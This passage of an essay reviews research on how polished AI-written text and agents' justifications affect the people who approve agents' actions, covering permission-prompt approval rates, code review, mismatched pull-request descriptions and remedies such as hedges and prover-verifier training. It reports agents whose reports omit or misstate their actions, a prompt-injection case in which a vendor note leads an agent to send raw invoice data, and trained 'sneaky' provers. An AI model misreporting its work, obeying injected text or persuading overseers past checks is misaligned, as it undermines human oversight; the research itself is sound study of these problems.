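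The readers rated pitches written with ChatGPT slightly higher for quality, at 2.91 out of 5 compared with 2.83 for those written without it. But on average they put the chance that the writer was an expert at 45% in both cases. This is evidence against the simpler of the two harms, in which polish makes readers more favourable to all writers, at least when readers can see from a label where the polish came from.

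The two ends of the 4 to 9% overall rise in screening errors come from different measures. The 4% is based on how unsure the readers were, and the 9% comes from the logarithm of their squared errors. The ordinary squared error was about the same with ChatGPT (0.31) as without it (0.30), and chance could easily explain the difference.

The measures disagree because readers made fewer extreme judgements when writers had used ChatGPT. The proportion of estimates that were confident and right fell from 22.2% to 18.9%, and the proportion that were confident and wrong fell from 17.2% to 15.8%. Taking logarithms gives a lot of weight to the loss of nearly perfect estimates and little to the reduction in very bad ones. It is therefore safer to say that readers became less certain, which is sensible when a text is less informative, than to say that they made more or larger mistakes.

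The readers were not good at this task even without ChatGPT, so they had little accuracy to lose. Half of the pitches came from experts, so answering 50% every time would have given a squared error of 0.25, which is lower than the readers' error with or without ChatGPT. Across both conditions, they put the chance of expertise above 60% for 36% of the experts' pitches and 32% of the non-experts'. A pitch rated above 60% was thus only about 1.15 times as likely to come from an expert as from a non-expert.

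The pitches written with ChatGPT were also harder to read. A standard formula based on word and sentence length put the unaided pitches at about the level of the last year of high school, and the ChatGPT pitches near the end of university. A reader could find the ChatGPT pitches more polished and still have to work harder to follow them. The ChatGPT version always came second, so some of the differences could come from having a second attempt.

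Like the employers who turned to work histories, these readers wanted other evidence when they trusted the text less. They were willing to pay $39.37 for a background check or market research when ChatGPT had helped with a pitch, compared with $37.27 when it hadn't.

*Labor market signals* (2026, forthcoming in the *Journal of Labor Economics*) reports two field experiments on cover letters. Language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but the improved letters did not bring more interview invitations. The improvements were mainly in standardised parts of the letter that had little influence on recruiters. Employers on Freelancer.com likewise placed little value on generic good writing. In both settings, readers may care little about much of what language models do best.

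When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on high-quality letters written by people. That makes sense if writing a good letter without help still takes effort. Knowing about AI use can therefore preserve some of the value of good writing as a cue, as long as some people still write without help and the reader can tell who they are.

### Complex writing in scientific papers

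The evidence from science concerns a different feature of writing. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) from three large repositories, covering January 2018 to June 2024.

To detect help from AI, Kusumegi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the words it used with those in the originals. They then looked for the same pattern in later abstracts. For preprints posted since 2023, they checked whether a journal or conference had published them by June 2024, and treated publication as a rough measure of quality.

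The study measured the complexity of writing, which rises with longer sentences and more syllables per word and is close to the opposite of ease of reading. "Nobody has used these accounts since January" would score as simple, and "utilisation of the aforementioned accounts has been non-existent subsequent to January" as complex. The study therefore shows whether a style of writing that used to accompany good work continued to do so, but it can't show that easy prose misled reviewers.

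Among preprints with no detected AI help, those with more complex abstracts were more likely to be published. Among preprints with detected help, this relationship was reversed in all three repositories. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal when they measured only word length or only promotional language. It also appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference in 2024.

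A likely explanation is that long words and dense sentences used to come from researchers who knew their subject well, but anyone can now produce them with a language model. Abstracts with detected AI help were, on average, more complex than the others. Oppenheimer's experiments similarly used a thesaurus to add long words to students' essays.

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex machine-written prose often disguises weak science. Their evidence that the science was weak is that reviewers and editors rejected it, so if it was weak, the prose didn't hide that from them very well. The reviewers and editors may have recognized that the papers had little value, or they may have disliked prose that sounded machine-written and marked down papers that were no worse than others. Publication depends on readers' reactions as well as on quality, so we can't use it to tell which of these happened.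 Galdin and Silbert avoid this problem by looking at how the job turned out, although that also depends on an employer's rating.

The detection method could also produce some of the pattern. It examines only abstracts and probably misses authors who heavily edit a model's text. The detected group would then contain many authors who left the text as it was, and its most complex abstracts might be the least edited. In that case, complexity would be a sign of carelessness, which could also have affected the research. Authors also chose whether to use AI, so the comparison doesn't show that AI help caused the reversal.

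The data end in June 2024, and the detector was built around GPT-3.5. Language models have changed a great deal since then, and researchers use them for more than wording, so the direction of the link may have changed again.

An editor who can't tell which authors used AI has to judge aided and unaided papers in the same way. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50% of complex papers and 40% of simple ones are sound when written without AI help, and 35% and 45% when written with it. Suppose also that complex writing is equally common in both groups. If one paper in ten has had AI help, 48.5% of complex papers and 40.5% of simple ones are sound, so complexity is still a useful sign of soundness. If half have had help, the figure is 42.5% for both, and the editor can't use complexity to judge soundness. An approver who receives requests from both colleagues and agents would face the same problem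 if the requests didn't show who wrote them.

Editors also have more to read. Researchers who started using language models posted between 36% and 60% more preprints than similar researchers who did not, depending on the repository. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on authors' reputations and institutions. They did not measure whether this has happened, but it would resemble the shift towards work histories on Freelancer.com.

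### From many applicants to one agent

The request to delete 41,200 customer accounts mentions the company's retention policy. From a colleague, this might once have shown that she had looked the policy up, just as a tailored proposal showed that a worker had read the job post. But an agent that has the policy in its instructions can mention it in every request with no extra effort. Given the evidence from Freelancer.com, an approver has good reason to stop treating such details as a sign that someone has thought about this particular deletion.

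There is less reason to worry about losing smooth prose as a cue. Tailoring depends on content, so a badly spelt note can still be well tailored. An approver would learn far more from "checked w/ mobile team, app users not in this list" than from a page of good general prose. On the marketplace, generic quality was a weak cue even before ChatGPT, and the studies of pitches and preprints found that AI help made writing harder to read. None of this research measured what happens when ease of reading stops being informative.

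Employers, unlike approvers, were trying to predict how able a worker was, because the work had not started yet. An approver has to judge one specific action that the agent has already chosen, and that action can be wrong even if the agent is very capable, for example because it misread the login column.

A single agent has no rivals to compare it with, so the closest parallel is a comparison between letters by the same worker. Cui and colleagues found that, before the tool arrived, a worker's more tailored letters were more likely to win the job than that worker's other letters, though the link was about half as strong as across all workers. Galdin and Silbert found that a given worker's proposals were more tailored when the worker spent longer on them. Neither study tested whether a worker then did better on the jobs with the more tailored letters, which would correspond to testing whether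 an agent's better-written requests are sounder than its other requests.

The evidence that readers adapt applies better to people approving an agent's requests, though with limits. Employers could compare many letters, and most had probably heard that applicants were using AI, whereas an approver sees requests one at a time and may never have seen a rough one from the same agent. Employers could also turn to work histories, which differ between applicants. An agent's record is the same for every request in the queue, so an approver who stops trusting smooth prose has less to judge by.

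Galdin and Silbert expect that making writing easier will do the most harm when people write to persuade, and will help when they write to inform. A worker competing with 60 others wants the job whether or not someone else would do it better. An AI agent need not have a similar incentive. Training that rewards it for getting requests approved may make its explanations resemble job applications. But if it is rewarded for helping the approver decide correctly, easier writing could help it include the most important information, such as a warning that the login column doesn't cover the phone app.

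## What is known about people approving the actions of AI agents

Participants who rate a statement only have to decide whether it is true, while an approver has to predict what the agent's action will do and decide whether people want that result. The agent's reason can be true even when the action is a mistake, as with the customer accounts that really had no recorded logins. But an approver can often inspect the action itself, such as a command, a code change or a payment, and may notice a problem that the agent's reason leaves out.

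Inspecting a proposed action doesn't always reveal what is wrong with it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A malicious note from a vendor leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. To see the problem, the user would have to know how the agent made the file several steps earlier.

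Approvers also decide quickly and often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people each approved or denied 18 actions in a simulated day, taking an average of 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action. Such speed can be sensible when few actions are irreversible. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 355,942 actions from real coding sessions, and only 0.3% matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared whether they could undo an action, and how closely they watched an agent depended on the risk but also on time and fatigue.

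### How often users say yes

Most of the public figures come from Anthropic and concern its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Neither post gives the number of prompts or the period covered, so the difference may not reflect a real increase.

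An approval rate of 97% could result from excellent judgement or from no judgement at all. If 3% of requests were unsound, an approver who rejected only those would accept 97%, but so would one who rejected 3% at random. Anthropic thinks most prompts are for safe, routine commands, but also that many users click without reading.

Persuasive prose seems an unlikely explanation for most of these approvals. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. A plan normally contains much more explanation than a prompt asking permission to run a single command, so if good prose won approval, users should approve plans more often than prompts. The comparison is imperfect, though, because users may reject a plan just as a convenient way to ask for changes.

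Anthropic tested whether people catch bad requests by paying 1,053 professional testers to work in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. If the testers accepted ordinary prompts as often as Claude Code's users do, they were about 11 percentage points more likely to accept an ordinary prompt than the dangerous one.

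In a test reported by Anthropic, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habit or fatigue would explain this better than wording, since a dangerous command is no more persuasive late in a session than early on. The testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been quicker to approve commands from the start. Anthropic doesn't mention any persuasive argument presented with the commands, so people can evidently approve bad actions without one. But the testers were not protecting their own files, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change to its product.

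That change was to "auto mode", in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. Since 14 August 2026, it has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans. To compare it with manual approval, Anthropic had a model grade real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Unlike an acceptance rate, these figures partly reflect the quality of what users let through. However, users chose the mode themselves, and cautious people may choose manual approval when the work is risky.

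### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers interactive users who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Blockchain News reports that new users let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

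Experienced users may therefore be switching from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. They may also just be changing a setting they never liked, since Anthropic points out that the default at the time required them to approve each action. They also weren't typical users, since someone who signed up in late September would have needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 by February, when Anthropic published the figures.

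Either way, these users no longer make approval decisions that can be counted. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. The 97% therefore covers only the requests that still reach a person.

### Review at a firm where AI raised output

Code review produces better records, because a company can see what happened to a change after someone approved it. A colleague normally reviews each proposed change, called a pull request, before it joins the main code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI. They analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

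By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The monthly number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its level then.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
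| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |
| Merged into the main code | 91% | 85% |

Even among the pull requests that people reviewed, the share with a written comment fell from 44% to 31%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer who approves without comment may still have read the change closely and had nothing to add. But the heavier workload is enough to explain less thorough review, whether or not AI-written descriptions are more convincing.

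He and colleagues compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-labelled ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a merge. If polished descriptions put reviewers at ease, we would expect fewer comments and faster merges. But the AI-labelled changes may have been more complex in ways the adjustment missed, and the researchers did not measure how polished the descriptions were.

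Code quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but stress that such measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. A company that examines its code less may also take longer to find the problems in it.

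People can miss hidden defects in an agent's code even when they check it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect, or code that visibly failed its tests. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling very confident. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it.

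### Descriptions that don't match the change

A wrong description can mislead an approver who relies on it. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) looked for inaccurate descriptions among 23,247 pull requests that five agents had submitted to popular public projects. They gave each pull request a score based on whether the length of the description suited the amount of code changed, whether the agent had changed the types of file that the description mentioned, and whether the wording fit the kind of task.

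The score flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. Projects accepted 28.3% of these and 80.0% of the rest. The flagged requests were still less likely to succeed after adjustment for the agent, type of task and size of the change.

The lower acceptance rate for flagged pull requests is weak evidence that reviewers were catching misleading descriptions. More than half of the flagged requests (234) came from GitHub Copilot, and projects accepted only 3.4% of those. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% for flagged requests and 82% for the others. Many of the mismatches were also easy to spot. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and for stock phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that some of the rejected requests were unfinished. Flagged requests also received fewer comments than the others (0.37 on average, compared with 0.64), so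 there is little sign that people rejected them after a close reading.

The score also missed 45% of the clear mismatches in a hand-labelled sample. It is least likely to detect the cases that matter most here, where a description is well written but the change does something slightly different. Reviewers may miss those too. When Gong and colleagues sorted 432 partial and complete mismatches by hand, the most common problem (45.4%) was that the description included changes the agent had not made.

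Acceptance rates vary widely even without mismatches. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that projects accepted 83% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 45% of those from Copilot. These agents can presumably all write fluent descriptions, so much of the difference probably comes from the code, the tasks or how people use each agent.

A description can also be accurate but incomplete. In the 5,851 coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the agent mentioned only about one in eleven of its actions in its closing report. Some omissions are reasonable, because nobody wants a summary that lists every file the agent opened. More worryingly, coverage was about the same whether or not a person later had to correct the work, so an approver couldn't use the completeness of a report to judge which sessions had gone wrong.

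The reports also drifted towards the agent's original plan as its actions departed from that plan. This resembles confabulation because the reports partly described what the agent would have been expected to do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how often reports made false claims, but they drew no conclusion because the judgments of the model they used to check the claims differed too often from a human reader's. They did not test how readers responded to the reports.

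### Experiments that keep the actions the same

Records from real work can't isolate the effect of persuasive wording, because the requests also differ in other ways. To measure that effect, experimenters have to show different people the same actions with different wording.

Yan did this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Eleven of the 18 actions in the simulated day were necessary for the user's tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The group that decided on every action allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones and 40.3% of the others. They paid attention to what the agent proposed to do, since 88% let it call the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

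Another group first set general rules, which could allow a type of action, forbid it or require the agent to ask. Most of them chose "ask". When the agent then asked about actions that went beyond the tasks, they approved 66.8% of them. The descriptions were identical to those the first group saw, so approval can vary widely even when the wording doesn't change. Selection may explain part of the gap, since this group saw only requests they hadn't already allowed or forbidden. Some participants may also have been happy to have a lounge pass, so some of these approvals may not have been mistakes.

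Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each make 12 decisions using one of four approval screens, which differed in what they showed the approver. Half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions. The study did not vary the agent's prose. The last column is calculated from their results.

| Approval screen | Harmless actions approved | Unsafe actions approved | Median time | Discernment |
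|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 91.7% | 55.0% | 16.3 s | 36.7 points |
| Plus exact details of the action | 90.0% | 43.3% | 23.4 s | 46.7 points |
| Plus the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 87.5% | 32.5% | 38.6 s | 55.0 points |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 85.8% | 24.2% | 33.2 s | 61.7 points |

Most of the improvement came from giving approvers more facts. The last two screens contain the same facts, but one lists events in order, while the other states what the action would do and links to the evidence. Comparing them is the closest any of these studies comes to testing presentation alone. Better organisation seemed to reduce unsafe approvals by an adjusted 7.9 points, but the interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. If the effect is real, clearer presentation made these approvers more discerning.

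Anthropic ran a related test on its automatic approver, the AI system behind auto mode. The approver normally receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, because Anthropic worried that the agent might talk it into a bad decision. When the engineers added the agent's prose and the results of its earlier actions, the approver became worse at judging a set of real cases in which agents had overstepped. Anthropic suspects that the agent's framing was partly to blame. But the set contained only 52 cases, and the engineers added both kinds of text at once, so it is unclear which one made the approver worse. Longer text may also be harder for a model to use, and people may react differently.

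### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied only the wording of an agent's justification while people decided whether to approve the same action. In a simple design, an agent would ask to pay an invoice, and each approver would see one of these four reasons.

| | Polished | Rough |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | "The payment ledger has no entry for this invoice, so it is still unpaid." | "payment ledger has no entry for this invoice so its still unpaid" |
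| Unsound | "The purchase order has the same amount as this invoice, so it is still unpaid." | "purchase order has same amount as this invoice so its still unpaid" |

The purchase order would show the same amount even if the company had already paid, so the approver should ask for better evidence before accepting the unsound reason. The experiment would need many such sets, each with rough and polished versions that match in claims, length and stated confidence. The main question would be whether people are worse at telling sound reasons from unsound ones when the reasons are polished. Another group could see the request without a reason, to show how much any explanation matters. Some participants could also have access to the ledger, to test whether polish makes people less likely to open it.

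However, like the experiments on repetition, this design can't show whether polishing everything removes a useful warning, because its sound and unsound reasons are equally likely to be roughly written. A test would need real requests that people wrote at work and that experts have since determined to be sound or unsound. One group of approvers would read the originals, and another would read versions in which an editor had corrected the prose but kept every claim and every "I think". If the second group were worse at telling sound requests from unsound ones, that would mean the rough prose had been helping. A third version without the expressions of doubt would show whether those had mattered more.

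If approvers accept around 80% of sound requests and 40% of unsound ones, the first design would need about 2,500 judgements for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in discernment. Hossain and colleagues collected fewer than half that many. The design would need even more judgements if some requests are much harder to judge than others.

Making half of the requests unsound keeps the experiment small, but it also makes people more wary. A more realistic version would show each person a single unsound request among dozens of sound ones, and would need about 750 people on the same assumptions. The 1,053 testers in Anthropic's study would have been enough to test the effect of polish, by attaching a rough reason to the dangerous command for half of them and a polished one for the rest.

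## Trials of other cues for the person who approves

An approver who can't judge a request by how smoothly it is written needs another way to tell sound requests from weak ones. A useful remedy has to make the approver better at telling them apart, and a general warning that AI systems make mistakes may not do that.

### Sources and visible contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested links to sources as a cue to whether an AI's answer is correct. Each of 308 people answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They saw answers from a fictional AI system, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three web pages, both or neither.

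| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

Discernment starts below zero because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones. Explanations raised acceptance of both kinds of answer. They seem to have improved discernment slightly, but this may be chance, since the margin of error on such a change is about 10 points. Sources alone improved discernment by 16 points, because people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. When an explanation accompanied the sources, acceptance of wrong answers went most of the way back up.

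Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When people opened at least one link for a question, they rejected Theta's wrong answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they left the links unopened and about 20% when there were no links. They also spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes against 1.1). Careful people may be more likely both to open links and to spot errors, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

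The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. A link to the login column would be too, and it would appear to support the agent's claim that 41,200 accounts have no logins since January 2024. If the agent has misread the column, the approver would need a link to a description of what it records, which the agent has no reason to include.

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then put the country's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. No explanation for a right answer contained a contradiction, so in this set a contradiction always meant the answer was wrong, yet most people who saw one accepted the answer anyway. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong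 answers contained contradictions, and the researchers didn't assign them at random, so something else about those three questions may have made people suspicious.

Software could highlight contradictions. This would not help with the deletion request, which is consistent. Training can also make contradictions rarer without making answers more accurate, as it did for the model Wen and colleagues studied.

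Questioning the system further may not help much either. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT and then try again with follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain why it might be wrong. The participants kept their first answer in 44 of 47 tasks. Their confidence rose in 19 tasks and fell in 8.

### Statements of doubt

An agent can express doubt in polished prose, which could give an approver some of the information that "i think" used to convey. Whether this works depends on where the doubts appear.

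In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. All but one group saw answers from a fictional search engine that was wrong half the time. In two groups, half of the answers opened with a randomly placed hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems"). A hedge was as likely on a right answer as on a wrong one, so its likelihood ratio was 1. Participants could look things up wherever they liked.

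The group with first-person hedges accepted 74.8% of all answers, compared with 80.9% in the group without hedges, and gave more correct answers (72.8% against 63.9%). Impersonal hedges had weaker effects, which could be due to chance, but the two kinds of hedge didn't reliably differ on either measure, so the evidence that the word "I" matters is weak. The next table splits the results by whether the search engine was right.

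| Group and answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges in the group | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 points |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 points |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 points |
| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 points |
| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 points |
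| No AI (own answer matched the search engine's) | 77.9% | 35.3% | 42.6 points |

Discernment was a little higher with a hedge that carried no information. Kim and colleagues call this breakdown exploratory, and the differences within each group may be chance, but a plausible explanation is that the hedge prompted people to check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for about 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. People without the AI searched for about 93% of the questions, and they told right from wrong best of all.

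People who saw first-person hedges were also less keen to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 in the group without hedges). A company that wants people to like its agent therefore has some reason to train it not to express doubt.

How confidently an answer is worded seems to greatly affect whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Every figure the paper lists is a multiple of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. If an agent wrote "I'm pretty sure" on every request, approvals would probably fall overall, but the approver would be no better at telling which requests to question.

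*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) directly compared well-placed and badly placed hedges. The study used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI system chooses one from 24 similar pieces. The 210 participants read the AI's message and judged whether the AI had picked the right piece. With the original messages, which often just repeated the person's description, participants accepted 78% of the wrong choices and did no better than chance at telling right choices from wrong ones.

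In another condition, the messages described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt only when the choice was wrong. Participants accepted 36% of the wrong choices and 74% of the right ones, a discernment of 38 points. The researchers used the correct answers to decide which messages would express doubt. No agent has those answers, so this result shows how much people could gain from a perfect warning.

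In a more realistic version, Poelitz and colleagues placed the same hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which they measured by asking it how likely each piece was to be the right one. That uncertainty was higher for a wrong choice than for a right one only about 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Participants deferred to these hedges without making better decisions, and the researchers conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. In the medical experiment, even random hedges may have helped a little, probably because people could search the web. In this experiment, participants couldn't see the board, so a hedge gave them a reason to doubt the model's choice but they had no way to check it.

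In the example of the hundred proposals, hedges that are about this informative might appear in 6 of the 20 weak proposals (30%) and 16 of the 80 sound ones (20%). An approver who rejected all 22 would stop 6 weak proposals but lose 16 sound ones. Checking all 22 thoroughly would catch the 6 weak ones, compared with 4 or 5 from checking 22 proposals at random.

Matching hedges to the model's confidence, as Steyvers and colleagues did, also fails to flag errors the model makes with high confidence. When several pieces fitted the description in the puzzle, the model's error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but its uncertainty barely changed.

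Showing uncertainty in finer detail isn't necessarily better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty shown for individual words or parts of words, for relations and for the whole answer. The word-level display made people agree with the AI more overall, and according to the paper's conclusion, such cues may not help people detect errors. Marking uncertain relations led people to open fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the AI's account of its own doubts. An approver might likewise see one doubtful claim marked in a request and assume that someone had verified the rest.

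### Deciding first, or waiting

Another approach changes when the approver sees the agent's reasoning. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs meant to make people think before they follow an AI system. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI suggested what to replace, and a quarter of its suggestions were wrong because it overlooked the most important ingredient.

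In the first design, participants made their own choice and could revise it after seeing the AI's suggestion. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants either saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with a note on the AI's confidence, or had no AI.

When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its suggestion right away chose the suggested ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who used the three designs. The first group found the correct ingredient 8% of the time, and the group with the designs found it 27% of the time. People without any AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

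Over all questions, however, the designs made no difference (57% correct, compared with 56%). These averages imply that people followed right suggestions about 72% of the time when they saw them at once, and about 67% of the time when they used the designs. Discernment was roughly 8 points without the designs and 19 points with them. The gain on wrong suggestions and the loss on right ones cancelled out because right suggestions were three times as common. They need not cancel out for an approver, because the two kinds of mistake aren't equally harmful.

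Buçinca and colleagues found no reliable differences among the three designs, so making people commit to an answer may be no better than making them wait. Participants rated the system as more complex with the designs than without them (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They rated their trust in it and their wish to use it only slightly lower, and chance could explain those differences. People who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so satisfaction surveys are a poor guide to which approval screen a company should buy.

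*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compares cognitive forcing functions for plans that an AI system proposes to carry out. Reviewing such plans is closer to approving an agent's actions. According to the paper, too much disruption can increase people's mental load and reduce their performance or trust.

A 30-second wait on each of 50 prompts would add up to 25 minutes, and the approvers in Yan's simulated day spent only about eight seconds per action. A company could reserve the delay for the few actions it can't reverse.

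Deciding before reading the reason also requires some independent knowledge. Participants in the meal experiment could see the potatoes on the plate. An approver who sees only "delete 41,200 accounts" has nothing to judge by unless the screen also shows some of the accounts. A random sample of twenty, shown with their latest payments, would probably include one or two customers who had paid last month.

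### Adding roughness on purpose

If smooth prose reassures people too much, a company might be tempted to tell its agent to write badly, for example by dropping capitals, leaving in typing errors and writing "shouldnt" for "shouldn't".

Rough prose was informative in the hundred proposals only because it was more common in the weak ones. Suppose the agent's software now adds errors to 30 of the 100 proposals at random. On average, 6 of those 30 will be weak, the same 20% as among all proposals. An approver who remembers the old pattern will think half of them are weak and reject sound ones. If the software adds errors to all 100, the approver can't use roughness to tell them apart, and may simply approve less.

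Rough writing might still prompt people to check, as the random hedges may have done. But a hard-to-read font didn't improve people's reasoning in the large replication by Meyer and colleagues, and a typing error is even less of a hint about what to look up.

Roughness could become a real cue if it were tied to the quality of the reasoning. For instance, the software might add errors only when the model's confidence was low. But the approver would have to know what the errors meant, and a sentence such as "I haven't checked whether this column includes the phone app" would convey the same doubt and name the claim to check. The link is more natural when an agent's unedited working notes are confused because its reasoning was confused. To preserve that cue, the software would have to leave the roughness in place, and the approver would have to read much longer texts.

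### Training for solutions that people can check

Developers can also change what they reward. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. They hoped that solutions a weak model can check would also be easier for people to check. Training went in rounds:

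1. The verifier sees right and wrong solutions to the same problems and learns to give the right ones higher scores.
2. The prover receives new problems and, at random, one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it should solve the problem correctly, and in the "sneaky" role it should produce a wrong solution that looks right. Reinforcement learning rewards it for convincing the verifier in the way its role requires.
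3. The round stops once the sneaky solutions are as convincing to the verifier as the helpful ones.
4. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples, return both models to their original state and start again.

In the version that worked best, the reward depended on a solution's score, s, which is the verifier's score minus the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem:

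- s, if s is above zero and the solution fits the role
- −s, if s is above zero and the solution doesn't fit the role
- −1, if s is zero or below

A helpful prover therefore loses more reward when its wrong solution is more convincing. In the training that Wen and colleagues studied, by contrast, a convincing argument for a wrong answer could earn a high reward.

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained another prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but it worked through each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. Contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, took longer to judge these solutions and made more mistakes than with the original model's.

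The helpful prover was much more accurate than the original model but less accurate than the one trained only for right answers. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately after later rounds than after earlier ones. By the end they did about as well as with the original model's solutions, so the training made the model more accurate without making its solutions much harder or easier to check.

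The method also produces a model that is good at writing subtle mistakes. In a pilot test, which the researchers describe as flawed, contractors got worse at judging solutions with such mistakes over successive rounds. Training worked well when the verifier was about a thousandth the size of the prover. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read, and one about a ten-thousandth the size made training unstable.

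One attraction is that a confabulated justification would do little harm here. If every step of a solution is valid, the answer is right however the model found it. Similarly, an approver who could confirm that all 41,200 customers had left wouldn't need to know whether the agent had taken the list from an old script.

Mathematics problems have known answers, though, and a checker needs only what is on the page. To train an agent this way on deletion requests, a developer would need thousands of past requests with a reliable record of which ones were mistakes. A request that was easy to follow could still pass all the verifier's checks if neither model had any information about the phone app.

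### The deletion request in four fields

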